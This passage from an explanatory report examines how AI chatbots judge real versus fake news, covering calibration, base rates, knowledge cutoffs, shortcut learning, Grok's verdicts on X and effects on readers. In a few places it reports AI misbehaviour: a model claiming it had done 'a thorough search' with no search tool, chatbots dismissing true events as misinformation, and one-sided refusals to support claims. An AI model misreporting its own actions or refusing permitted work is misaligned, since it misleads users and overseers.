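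The better threshold must be higher than 0.86. A lower one would flag at least 47.8% of the true claims, so even perfect recall would give a difference of no more than 0.522. Raising the threshold can't increase recall beyond 92.3%, so the false-positive rate at the better threshold must be 29.8% or less. Recall would fall to between 62.5% and 92.3%.

This also casts doubt on the assumption of equal bell curves, under which d-prime would be the same at every threshold. At the better threshold, d-prime would be at least 1.77, against 1.48 at 0.86. Some of that difference could be due to chance, since the set had only 201 true claims.

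The full-sized model did better on both measures, mainly because it gave true claims much lower scores. Chuai and colleagues still used the mini version for the main study, because scoring millions of posts with the larger model would have cost more.

A threshold chosen on PolitiFact claims may not suit ordinary posts. Posts on X that carried a displayed Community Note had an average score of 0.732, lower than the 0.763 for PolitiFact's "Mostly True" claims. Posts with no matching note averaged 0.467. PolitiFact picks claims that somebody thought worth checking, so the model probably flags a much smaller share of everyday true posts than 47.8%.

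Chuai and colleagues describe the flagged posts as content that the model classified as misleading, not as verified misinformation. Consistent over-flagging does less harm in their study than it would in moderation, because they compared the same accounts before and after a correction. But over-flagging could still hide a small change in how often people posted misleading claims.

### Where the threshold should be

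Leaning towards "fake" can improve accuracy when most claims are false. Calculated from the published rates, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on the PolitiFact claims was about 88.6%. Answering "false" every time would have been right 90.7% of the time, the share of claims that were false. If accuracy on that set were the only goal, the model should have leaned further towards "false".

The best threshold depends on the harm each error does. Suppose that an item has a probability *p* of being fake. Flagging it does harm if it is real, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Passing it does harm if it is fake, and the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the better choice when

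*p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for labeling a story fake is 50%. If wrongly flagging a real story does four times as much harm as missing a fake, the threshold rises to 80%. If missing a fake is four times as harmful, it falls to 20%.

This rule works only if the model is well calibrated. A model that gave every fake item a score of 0.9 and every real item 0.7 would separate the two perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 would label everything fake.

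Even a well-calibrated model's scores need correcting when the base rate changes. Suppose a model gives correct probabilities for a collection in which half the news is fake, and a platform then uses it on a stream in which only 5% is fake. A score of 50% means that the content is equally consistent with a real story and a fake one, so the correct probability in the stream is the base rate of 5%.

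For other scores, the correction uses odds, the probability that an item is fake divided by the probability that it is real. If *b* is the true base rate and *a* is the base rate that the model assumes, then

corrected odds = model's odds × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

When the model assumes that half of all news is fake, the correction looks like this:

| Model's score | Correct probability if 5% of news is fake |
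|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the platform should therefore flag only items that score above 95%. If flagging a real item is four times as harmful as missing a fake one, the cut-off rises to about 98.7%. The correction assumes that the real and fake items in the stream otherwise resemble those in the original collection, which may well be untrue.

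Fact-checkers' archives are an even worse guide to how much ordinary news is fake. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles gave a "True" or "Mostly True" verdict. If a model had learned to expect that mix and gave an item a 50% chance of being fake, the corrected chance would be less than 1% in a stream where 5% of items are fake.

The same reasoning gives the best value of *c* when the two bell curves are equally wide:

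best *c* = ln[((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)] / d-prime

For a model with a d-prime of 1.48, a base rate of 5% and equally harmful errors, the best *c* is about +2.0. At that setting, the model would flag about 3 in 1,000 real items and catch about one fake in ten. That is a poor detector, but any lower threshold would add more wrong flags than correct ones. To catch most fakes, a platform would have to accept many wrong flags or find a model that is better at telling real news from fake.

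### Models' stated confidence

Chatbot users rarely see a calibrated probability. The closest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is, but models usually overstate their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reviews earlier work and reports this overconfidence across models, subjects and ways of asking.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) lists remedies that include asking a model to consider other possible answers first and combining its confidence over several responses.

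*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) compared models' stated confidence on three fact-checking data sets with a measure that combines a model's internal certainty and the consistency of its reasoning. The combined measure was better calibrated than stated confidence across several model families.

The study used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If a model gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 20 points. The measure doesn't separate overconfidence in "fake" verdicts from overconfidence in "real" ones, so a high calibration error isn't evidence that a model labels real news as fake too often.

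However, overconfidence makes the cost rule unsafe. Suppose a platform flags only items with at least an 80% chance of being fake, and the 100 verdicts in the example were all "fake". The platform would flag all 100 items, although the true chance was only 70%.

The confidence that small models state may provide almost no usable signal. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Raising the confidence threshold hardly changes such a model's verdicts, because nearly every answer clears it. Uncertainty measured from the model's output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

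A model may hold more information about its likely errors than its stated confidence reflects. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of models' inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond only weakly to whether an answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably.

Better confidence estimates would also help a model decide when to abstain. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between answering more claims and making fewer mistakes on those answered. Abstaining on the least confident verdicts reduces the error rate only if those verdicts are wrong more often than the others.

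### Guessing when they don't know

Leading models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer a question rather than answer it wrongly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gave no wrong answers would score 0%, even if it answered few questions correctly.

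In autumn 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the September figures are not directly comparable with the later ones.

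A model can know more and still guess more. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The published scores imply the following split:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68% | 22% | 10% |
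| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude's hallucination rate would then be about 69%, although it answered more questions correctly. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would hide the difference. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the test that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages developers to build models that attempt every question.

These rates apply only loosely to news verdicts. A chatbot that can search may find the answer instead of guessing, and a prompt that allows only "real" or "fake" forces even a cautious model to choose. The questions also ask models to supply facts, not to judge someone else's claim, so the results don't show whether a model guessing about an unfamiliar event would more often call it real or fake.

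## Why would a model doubt real news?

GPT-3.5 mostly labeled headlines "False" when it was uncertain but had to choose. GPT-4o, however, labeled about 40% of the newly invented articles in the Penn State competition as real. An explanation of why models label real news as fake therefore also has to allow for models that label fake news as real.

Five causes could lead a model to label real news as fake: missing knowledge, training text that rarely confirms claims, reliance on style or topic, the wording of the question, and caution learned in training. These causes can also combine. For example, a model may have no information about an event, have learned not to confirm unfamiliar claims, and be given a prompt that allows only "real" or "fake".

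### Missing knowledge

When a user asks about an event after a model's knowledge cutoff and the model can't search the web, it can say that it doesn't know, judge the claim by how plausible it sounds, or treat the lack of a record as a sign that the event never happened. A model that takes the last approach will label every such event fake, whether real or invented, so it will be wrong only about real news. ChatGPT's denial of the raid on Maduro fits this pattern.

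Treating silence as evidence is often sensible, though. Let *r* be the chance that the training data would mention an event if it had really happened. If the data never mention invented events, then finding no record changes the odds as follows:

odds that the event is real = earlier odds × (1 − *r*)

For the capture of a head of state several years before the cutoff, *r* might be 99%. If the model finds no record of it, a claim that started with even odds has about a 1% chance of being true. For an event after the cutoff, *r* is close to zero, so finding no record should barely change the model's estimate. The mistake is to apply the first calculation to an event after the cutoff.

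A model may mistake real news for fake if it doesn't recognise that an event may have happened after its training data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where models' knowledge stops, gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. A model with older data may answer that he is still alive, which is reasonable given its training but wrong.

If missing knowledge causes over-flagging, a model should reject a larger share of true news items published after its training cutoff than of those published before it. It should also catch a larger share of the false ones. If the false-positive rate were the same before and after the cutoff, that would count against this explanation.

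*RealFactBench* compared seven models on claims from before and after their cutoffs and allowed them to answer "Unknown". One of its measures, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing.

| Model | MCC, older claims | MCC, newer claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", newer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.405 | −0.022 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
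| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.332 | 0.003 | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.360 | −0.066 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.296 | 0.040 | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.396 | 0.085 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 0.377 | 0.183 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.471 | 0.291 | 5.6% | 9.0% |

All seven models became less accurate and more likely to answer "Unknown". An MCC of zero means that a model calls true and false claims false equally often, so the first three models barely distinguished true from false among newer claims. But the MCC doesn't show whether they leaned towards "true" or "false", because a model would score zero whether it called 90% or 10% of both kinds false.

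An early test shows that a model can also accept claims its training data doesn't cover. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) had ChatGPT score statements from PolitiFact, with 80 to 100 counting as True or Mostly True. ChatGPT gave scores in that range to 58.3% of statements from the period its training data covered and 53.2% of later ones. PolitiFact had rated 72% of the later statements False or Pants on Fire. Even if ChatGPT gave high scores to all the other later statements, it must have given them to about 35% of those PolitiFact had rejected.

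Accuracy can even rise after the cutoff, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the test by Saju and colleagues and for GPT-4o, which went from 73% to 80%. This is consistent with the explanation, because a larger share of the later claims may be false. Always answering "false" would have been correct for at least 72% of the later PolitiFact statements. That strategy would score zero on MCC, so the *RealFactBench* results are better evidence that the models had less information about newer claims.

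A model may also have knowledge relevant to claims made after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past that date. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that many newly published fact-checks concern old facts, and a model can settle some others by combining facts it already has. General knowledge can help too. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged 800 false claims about events after its cutoff and gave general knowledge as its basis for 370 of them, although that count relies on the model's own account. The difference between older and newer claims would therefore understate the effect of having no relevant knowledge.

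So missing knowledge makes models less reliable and often less willing to give a verdict, but it doesn't determine whether they answer "real" or "fake". None of these comparisons reports false-positive rates before and after the cutoff, which would test this directly.

### Training text that rarely confirms claims

Fact-checkers mostly publish debunkings. Wack and Warren, citing *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), report that 29% of Snopes's verdicts and 11% of PolitiFact's were True or Mostly True. These shares are probably low because of which claims fact-checkers choose, not because their ratings are unusually harsh. Lee and colleagues compared two fact-checkers' verdicts on 749 matching claims and found only one conflict after allowing for minor differences in rating scales.

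These archives repeatedly present a claim for checking and then give reasons why it is wrong. A model trained on them could learn to predict a debunking whenever a prompt has that form, whatever the claim says. In PolitiFact's mix of verdicts, the odds are 89 to 11 against a rating of True or Mostly True. A model that started from those odds would need evidence favouring truth by about eight to one to give a claim an even chance of being true. With Snopes's mix, it would need about two and a half to one.

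If this account is right, a model should call the same statement false more often when the prompt presents it as a claim to check than when it appears as an ordinary sentence in a news report. The change should affect true and false statements alike, making the criterion more negative while leaving d-prime about the same. It should be largest for unfamiliar events, because the model has little other information about them.

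This is still only a hypothesis, because the percentages describe what fact-checkers publish, not what a model learns from it. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a small model, one with fact-checks in its training data and one without, and comparing their verdicts on the same claims. ChatGPT rated more than half of the PolitiFact statements True or Mostly True, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis in which a model just copies PolitiFact's usual mix of verdicts.

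### Style and topic as stand-ins for truth

A detector can also learn to judge stories by features that often accompany fake news, such as an angry tone, instead of checking facts. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It works when fake and real stories keep their usual styles, but fails when a real story is written like a fake one. If a model relies on a shortcut, changing the style of a story without changing its facts should change the verdict.

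In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a severe test of this. They used Llama 3 to rewrite items from 16 data sets in contrasting styles, such as positive and negative or formal and informal. In the training examples, fake items mostly had one style and real items the other. The test examples reversed the pairing, so a detector that had learned to rely on style would give the wrong answer. Human reviewers found that the rewriting usually didn't change whether an item was true or false.

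| Detector | Normal accuracy | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Mistral, instructions only | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, instructions only | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

An accuracy of 6.4% is far worse than guessing. If half the test items were real, DeBERTa must have labelled at least 87% of the real ones fake. The detectors had evidently learned the styles. After training on items with altered sentiment, DeBERTa also became better at telling positive from negative text, an unrelated task.

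A detector can also use topic as a shortcut for judging whether news is real. When Wan and colleagues reversed the usual pairing of topics with real and fake items, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.1% on one data set, but only from 88.2% to 85.3% on GossipCop. The risk therefore depends on the material.

Wan and colleagues' test gives only limited support for their conclusion that models given only instructions are robust to shortcuts. Mistral and Llama 3 never saw the misleading training examples, so they could not learn the planted pattern. They were also not much better than guessing to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Llama 3's accuracy still fell by about a tenth when sentiment was reversed, so it may already have linked sentiment to truth to some extent.

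In a Brazilian study, *Too Good to Be True?* (2025), Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo looked more directly at chatbots that judge by style. They gave four models 92 true articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and 92 fake ones that fact-checkers had debunked. They told the models to ignore any prior knowledge of the events and to judge only features such as coherence, argument, sensational language and the use of sources.

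The four models caught between 94.6% and 100% of the fakes, but only Llama 3.1 70B recognised more than 90% of the true articles. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2) were therefore more likely to mislabel a real article than a fake one.

This result is consistent with a style shortcut but doesn't prove one. The fakes were well known enough for fact-checkers to debunk, so the models may have remembered them despite being told not to use their own knowledge. To check whether the models followed this instruction, Gambarra and colleagues read their explanations for six articles. Their prompt also began by telling each model that it was "a fake news detector", which could have made it more likely to label articles as fake. Running the same articles with a prompt that allowed the models to use their knowledge would help separate these effects.

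Other evidence about chatbots is less direct. *RealFactBench* reports that Moonshot-V1 labelled emotionally charged statements as rumours without enough evidence. Saju and colleagues suspect that models judge unfamiliar claims partly by their formality and level of detail, but they did not test this. Lai had real entertainment stories rewritten in a hard-news style, and false positives did not fall. An informal tone therefore can't be the whole explanation for the errors on those stories.

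### The wording of the question

Removing the "unsure" option has the clearest effect. If a model's other verdicts stay the same, then

new false-positive rate = old rate + (share of real items it was unsure about × share of those it now calls fake)

In the headline test by DeVerna and colleagues, a forced choice turned GPT-3.5's missing knowledge into errors on real news. The model labeled as false about two-thirds of the true headlines it had been unsure about. The forced choice accounts for nearly all of its jump from 0% to 65%.

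The same could happen with newer events. Suppose GPT-4o answered "Unknown" to 29% of true claims after its cutoff, as it did for newer claims overall in *RealFactBench*. If it then had to choose true or false and called two-thirds of those claims false, its false-positive rate would rise by about 19 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because GPT-4o might not guess in the same direction as GPT-3.5.

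Asking models for reasons barely changed GPT-3.5's false positives in the headline test. In the lie-detection study by Velutharambath and colleagues, however, it shifted the models from labeling too many statements truthful to labeling too many deceptive.

Limits on answer length can also distort the results. Xu and colleagues first allowed 128 tokens, or short pieces of text, per response. The reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking usually ran out of space before giving a verdict and scored about 1.8%. With 1,024 tokens, it averaged 54.6%. The unfinished answers don't show whether the model was too suspicious, so counting them as mistaken verdicts would be misleading.

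Leading requests can make a model give contradictory accounts of the same claim. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* asked Llama 3.1 8B to write about a false claim that the actor Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The model cited a biography as evidence that Apple had approached Connery when asked to support the claim, but called the story "a popular myth" when asked to refute it. So a user who asks why a story is fake may get a convincing case against it even if the story is true.

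The word "fake" and the order of the options could also affect a model's answer. "Fake" suggests deliberate invention, while "false" also covers honest mistakes, so a model might use the two labels differently. Lai's neutral prompt listed "real" before "fake", and Saju and colleagues' basic prompt listed "true" before "false". Comparing the two studies can't isolate either effect, because their models and material also differed. A simple way to test both effects would be to give one model the same items with each pair of labels in both orders, and repeat each version to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

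### Caution learned in training

Developers train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If this tuning penalises endorsing a false claim more than doubting a true one, the model may learn to avoid confirming claims. The tuned model should then confirm fewer claims than the base model, especially on sensitive subjects. If the base model were just as cautious, that would count against this explanation.

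*(Fact) Check Your Bias* shows how cautious a tuned model can be. It compares the verdicts Llama 3.1 8B gave on 500 claims from memory with those of a system that used models of the same size but retrieved evidence first. The last column below is calculated from the paper's agreement rates.

| Verdict from memory | Claims | Same verdict with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 8 |
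| Refuted | 133 | 108 |
| Supported | 99 | 38 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 2 |

The model gave no firm verdict from memory on nearly half the claims. Its firm verdicts were not too suspicious compared with those of the evidence-based system. That system reached a different verdict on 61 of the 99 claims the model called "supported", but on only 25 of the 133 it called "refuted". The system could also be wrong, so these disagreements don't measure the model's error rate.

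The evidence-based system refuted most of the 235 claims that the model had left unsettled. It refuted 334 claims in total, and at least 134 of them must have been among those 235. At least 48 of the unsettled claims ended up as "supported". These could have become false positives if the model had been forced to choose and had guessed "refuted".

The model refused to write in favour of claims much more often than against them. The researchers asked it for passages supporting or refuting each of the 500 claims. It refused at least once for 94 claims when asked to support them, but for only two when asked to refute them. One claim it refused to support was that 5G causes COVID-19.

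Refusing to defend that claim is different from doubting real news. The researchers don't report how many of the 94 claims were true, and the full system's final verdicts changed little. The result shows a one-sided reluctance that could harm true but controversial claims, but not that it did.

Refusal rates differ greatly between tuned models. On questions about events after their apparent cutoffs, *LLMLagBench* found rates from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attributed the variation to differences in training after the base model stage. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models refused 54% of questions about the latest instances of recurring events, such as the Olympics, and made up answers to only 5%. Refusing is safer than inventing an answer, and it leads to a false positive only if someone counts it as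 a "fake" verdict or removes the option to refuse.

Comparing base and tuned versions of the same model is a better test, but the results don't show that tuning consistently makes models more cautious. Xu and colleagues tested both versions of Qwen3-8B on the pre-event evidence that left most claims impossible to settle. The base model gave the appropriate answer 83.1% of the time and the tuned version 60.3%. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 84.2%, so the base model may have given that answer almost automatically. Even so, tuning seems to have made this model more likely to give a definite verdict.

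The same comparison doesn't show which version of Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to label real news as fake. The base version averaged 5.1% and the tuned version 50.0%, but that gap reflects a difference in following instructions, because the base version often failed to produce a label in the required format.

### Experimental evidence and stated reasons

The wording of the question has the best experimental support as a cause, because researchers changed the prompt while keeping the model and the items the same. Good evidence also shows that models judge claims about events after their training cutoff less reliably, but not that all models lean towards "fake" on such claims. Experiments clearly show shortcut learning in trained detectors, while the evidence for chatbots is weaker. Experiments on learned caution show one-sided refusals, but not that this caution makes models label more real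 news as fake. The effect of fact-check archives remains untested.

Some narrower explanations, such as Lai's account of why models label real celebrity stories as fake, rely on the models' stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdicts.

When Llama 3.1 8B judged the Connery claim from memory, it wrote that it had found no credible sources "after conducting a thorough search", although it had no search tool. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* also found faulty reasoning behind some correct verdicts.

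Researchers can test a model's stated reason for rejecting a story by changing the detail it refers to. If the stated reason for rejecting a celebrity divorce story is that no official source confirms it, they could add a real court filing to the article and run both versions several times. If the model rejects both versions at the same rate, the missing confirmation is probably not the main cause.

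## What happens when these verdicts reach the public?

Most chatbot conversations are private, but Grok replies to users publicly on X. These replies are therefore the best available record of what a chatbot tells people about the news.

### Grok's verdicts on X

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests, a 10% random sample of the replies in which users asked Grok questions such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. They left out requests about deleted posts and about posts that were themselves replies, and recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of the rest. A Claude model sorted the answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people also coded 100 of the answers. They agreed with Claude at least 95% of the time when both they and Claude chose "true" or "false", but only 74% across all four categories, mostly because Claude chose "mixed" more often.

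Of the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the other 2.1%. Excluding the posts with a mixed verdict or none gives the 51.4% "true" share mentioned earlier.

That near-even split doesn't mean that Grok makes both errors equally often. Like the flag rates for each party's posts, it also depends on how many of the posts are accurate, so very different error rates can produce the same 51.4%:

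| Posts that are accurate | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Posts judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 27.9% | 51.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 12.8% | 51.4% |
| 65% | 25% | 7.6% | 51.4% |
| Any share | 48.6% | 51.4% | 51.4% |

In the last row, the chatbot gives its verdicts at random.

Estimating the errors requires judging the posts independently. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge the posts in 600 requests, 200 for each of Grok's verdicts (true, false and mixed). The earlier estimate that Grok's two kinds of error are about equally common relies on those judgements and counts each post once.

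Counting every request separately changes the results slightly, because posts that Grok judged false drew more requests. Grok answered "true" in 46.9% of its definite answers, but an estimated 50.2% of those requests concerned accurate posts, based on Perplexity's judgements. On these figures, Grok wrongly rejected an accurate post in about 107 of every 1,000 definite answers and wrongly accepted an inaccurate one in about 74. The 95% range for the 50.2% estimate runs from 46.3% to 54.3%, which includes 46.9%, so the two errors could be equally common.

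Mixed answers also matter to someone asking about an accurate post. Perplexity found 100 of the 167 posts with mixed verdicts that it could resolve to be accurate. If the sample is representative, Grok's answers divide roughly as follows:

| Grok's answer | Accurate posts | Inaccurate posts |
|---|---|---|
| True | 63% | 14% |
| Mixed | 22% | 18% |
| False | 14% | 68% |

More than a third of accurate posts got less than a clear confirmation. Some of those mixed answers were probably reasonable, because Perplexity was instructed to ignore missing context and minor inaccuracies.

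A second comparison uses professional fact-checkers instead of another chatbot. According to Wack and Warren, Thomas Renault and colleagues had three fact-checkers rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain for *Fact-checking using AI* (2026). Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In the study's earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers clearly less often than they agreed with one another.

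By this measure, Grok disagreed with a professional about as often as another professional did, but its disagreements could still lean more heavily in one direction. Because the professionals often disagreed with each other, many of these posts also had no undisputed right answer to count errors against.

Users often get little help checking a verdict. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support.

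### Community Notes can't confirm a post

Community Notes, another system on X, might correct Grok's mistakes. Volunteers write notes that label a post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and other volunteers rate the notes. However, only notes labeling a post misleading can appear beneath it. Wack and Warren confirmed this in the published code, where both rules that select notes for display exclude notes verifying a post.

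Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes "Helpful" more often than notes that flagged a post (60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0%).

X stopped giving verifying notes a status in March 2022, explaining that raters often thought the post didn't need a note. The ratings from that year offer little support for treating these notes differently from notes that flag a post. Raters said a note wasn't needed in 11.2% of their "Not Helpful" ratings of verifying notes, but in 49.4% of those for flagging notes. X later resumed rating verifying notes, and its documentation describes plans to let them earn "Helpful" status.

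Under this rule, a Community Note can still warn readers about a false post that Grok accepts, but no note can appear beneath an accurate post to confirm it when Grok rejects it. Volunteers could flag Grok's answer as misleading, but it is a reply, and replies rarely get notes. Of the 5,384 replies in the sample that users had questioned, only one had a displayed note.

Even warnings about false posts are rare and slow. Only 3.3% of the top-level posts that users asked Grok about had a displayed note. The typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, while Grok typically answered in 59 seconds.

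Community Notes may also be losing volunteers to Grok. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used Community Notes activity in the three months before Grok's launch on X to forecast the next three. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the forecast. Other changes at X could have contributed, since the comparison is with a forecast and not with a similar platform without Grok.

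Community Notes can make the same kind of mistake as a chatbot. CJR describes a note that wrongly cast doubt on MSNBC's footage of a "No Kings" protest and set off accusations that the broadcaster had manipulated it. Screenshots of the note spread before volunteers had finished rating it.

### Real events that chatbots denied

ChatGPT's and Perplexity's denials that Nicolás Maduro had been captured are the best-documented cases of chatbots rejecting major news. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's account of the test, which used the free, default version of each chatbot because that is what most people use.

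Perplexity's wording made the mistake worse. Its answer accurately gave Maduro's status "as of late 2025", but it also dismissed the question's premise and blamed misinformation for any such claims. CJR argues that an answer like this could persuade users that somebody has manipulated them. A reader who had seen a correct report would then have reason to distrust its publisher.

Wired called the errors expected behaviour for models with old training data, but CJR called the failure to search a product defect, because companies advertise that these products can search the web. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system used less computing power on it. If surprising claims are more likely to trigger that flag, the system will check real but surprising news less carefully than ordinary news.

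In another case, chatbots misidentified real photographs that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had shared. According to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, an influencer cited a ChatGPT analysis that placed the photographs in the evacuation of Afghanistan. Grok made a similar mistake. PolitiFact found that the photographs were real and that the San Francisco Chronicle had published them. People on X argued for hours using the chatbots' answers before Grok corrected itself.

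These incidents show that a false positive can become evidence in a public accusation. But journalists report the most striking failures, so these cases are a poor measure of how common the error is.

### Tests in which chatbots accepted fakes

Fact-checkers who test chatbots on circulating falsehoods mostly find the opposite error, where a chatbot accepts a false claim as true, as Full Fact did in its 2026 tests. Several models also gave wrong answers after Full Fact had published articles on the claims, so publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it.

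Chatbots did better in Full Fact's newer benchmark, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions. None of the models repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions. Some did present outdated facts as current, so a model could call a true claim false if a user asked about a recent change in the law and it relied on the old version. The two tests used different questions, so the better results don't show that chatbots improved during the year.

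ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material about that year's conflict in the Middle East, but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

A larger test suggests that chatbots with web search can usually find breaking news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February. The questions came from same-day BBC coverage in six languages, and each had five possible answers. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 85.0%. All six did worst in Hindi, partly because they tended to consult English-language sources that gave different details.

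These scores can't be turned into false-positive rates because the questions were about details, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks, and presupposed that the event had happened. They also stated the date, which would help a chatbot recognise that it needed recent information. The answer options helped too, as models without web search scored 51% to 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a smaller trial without options, scores were 16% to 17% lower on average.

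When Suzgun and colleagues changed a fact in the question, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

This weakness can exist alongside denials like those about Maduro. A chatbot that searches may find the real event but miss a wrong detail in the user's question, while one that doesn't search may deny that the event happened. Which error the public sees more often therefore depends partly on how often chatbots search and what people ask.

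### What a wrong verdict does to readers

A wrong verdict does less harm if readers ignore it. DeVerna and colleagues tested this by showing their 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. One group of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

- headlines only
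- headlines with fact-checks by people
- headlines with ChatGPT's answers always visible
- headlines with ChatGPT's answers available at the click of a button

The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false headlines they believed. The table shows how each kind of fact-check changed discernment, compared with showing headlines alone.

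| Fact-checks | Change in belief discernment, in points (95% range) |
|---|---|
| By people | +18.1 (12.0 to 24.0) |
| By ChatGPT, always visible | −4.5 (−10.0 to +0.9) |
| By ChatGPT, optional | −0.3 (−5.5 to +5.0) |

ChatGPT's answers didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, even though they were right about most of the false headlines. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and had little effect on belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it provided little of the information that helped most.

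The model's mistakes also changed what people believed. Among people who always saw its answers, belief in the four true headlines it had labeled false was 12.75 points lower than among people who saw only the headlines (a range of 6.9 to 18.7 points). Belief in the two false headlines it had labeled "unsure" was 9.1 points higher. Some readers may have taken "unsure" as a sign that a claim was more plausible than they had thought.

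The overall effect of false positives depends on how many there are and how much each one changes people's minds:

fall in average belief in true news = false-positive rate × fall caused by each false positive.

In this test, ChatGPT wrongly rejected 20% of true headlines, and belief in those headlines fell by an average of 12.75 points. Averaged across all true headlines, the loss is about 2.6 points (20% × 12.75). If a newer chatbot had a false-positive rate of 5% and its mistakes were equally persuasive, average belief would fall by about 0.6 points, but each wrongly rejected story would still lose as much belief as before.

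In the comparison with human fact-checks, participants knew that ChatGPT had written its answers, but the researchers didn't tell them who had written the human ones. Some of the difference could therefore come from attitudes to AI rather than the quality of the answers. The 12.75-point figure is also based on only four headlines, so other wrongly rejected stories could produce a different effect.

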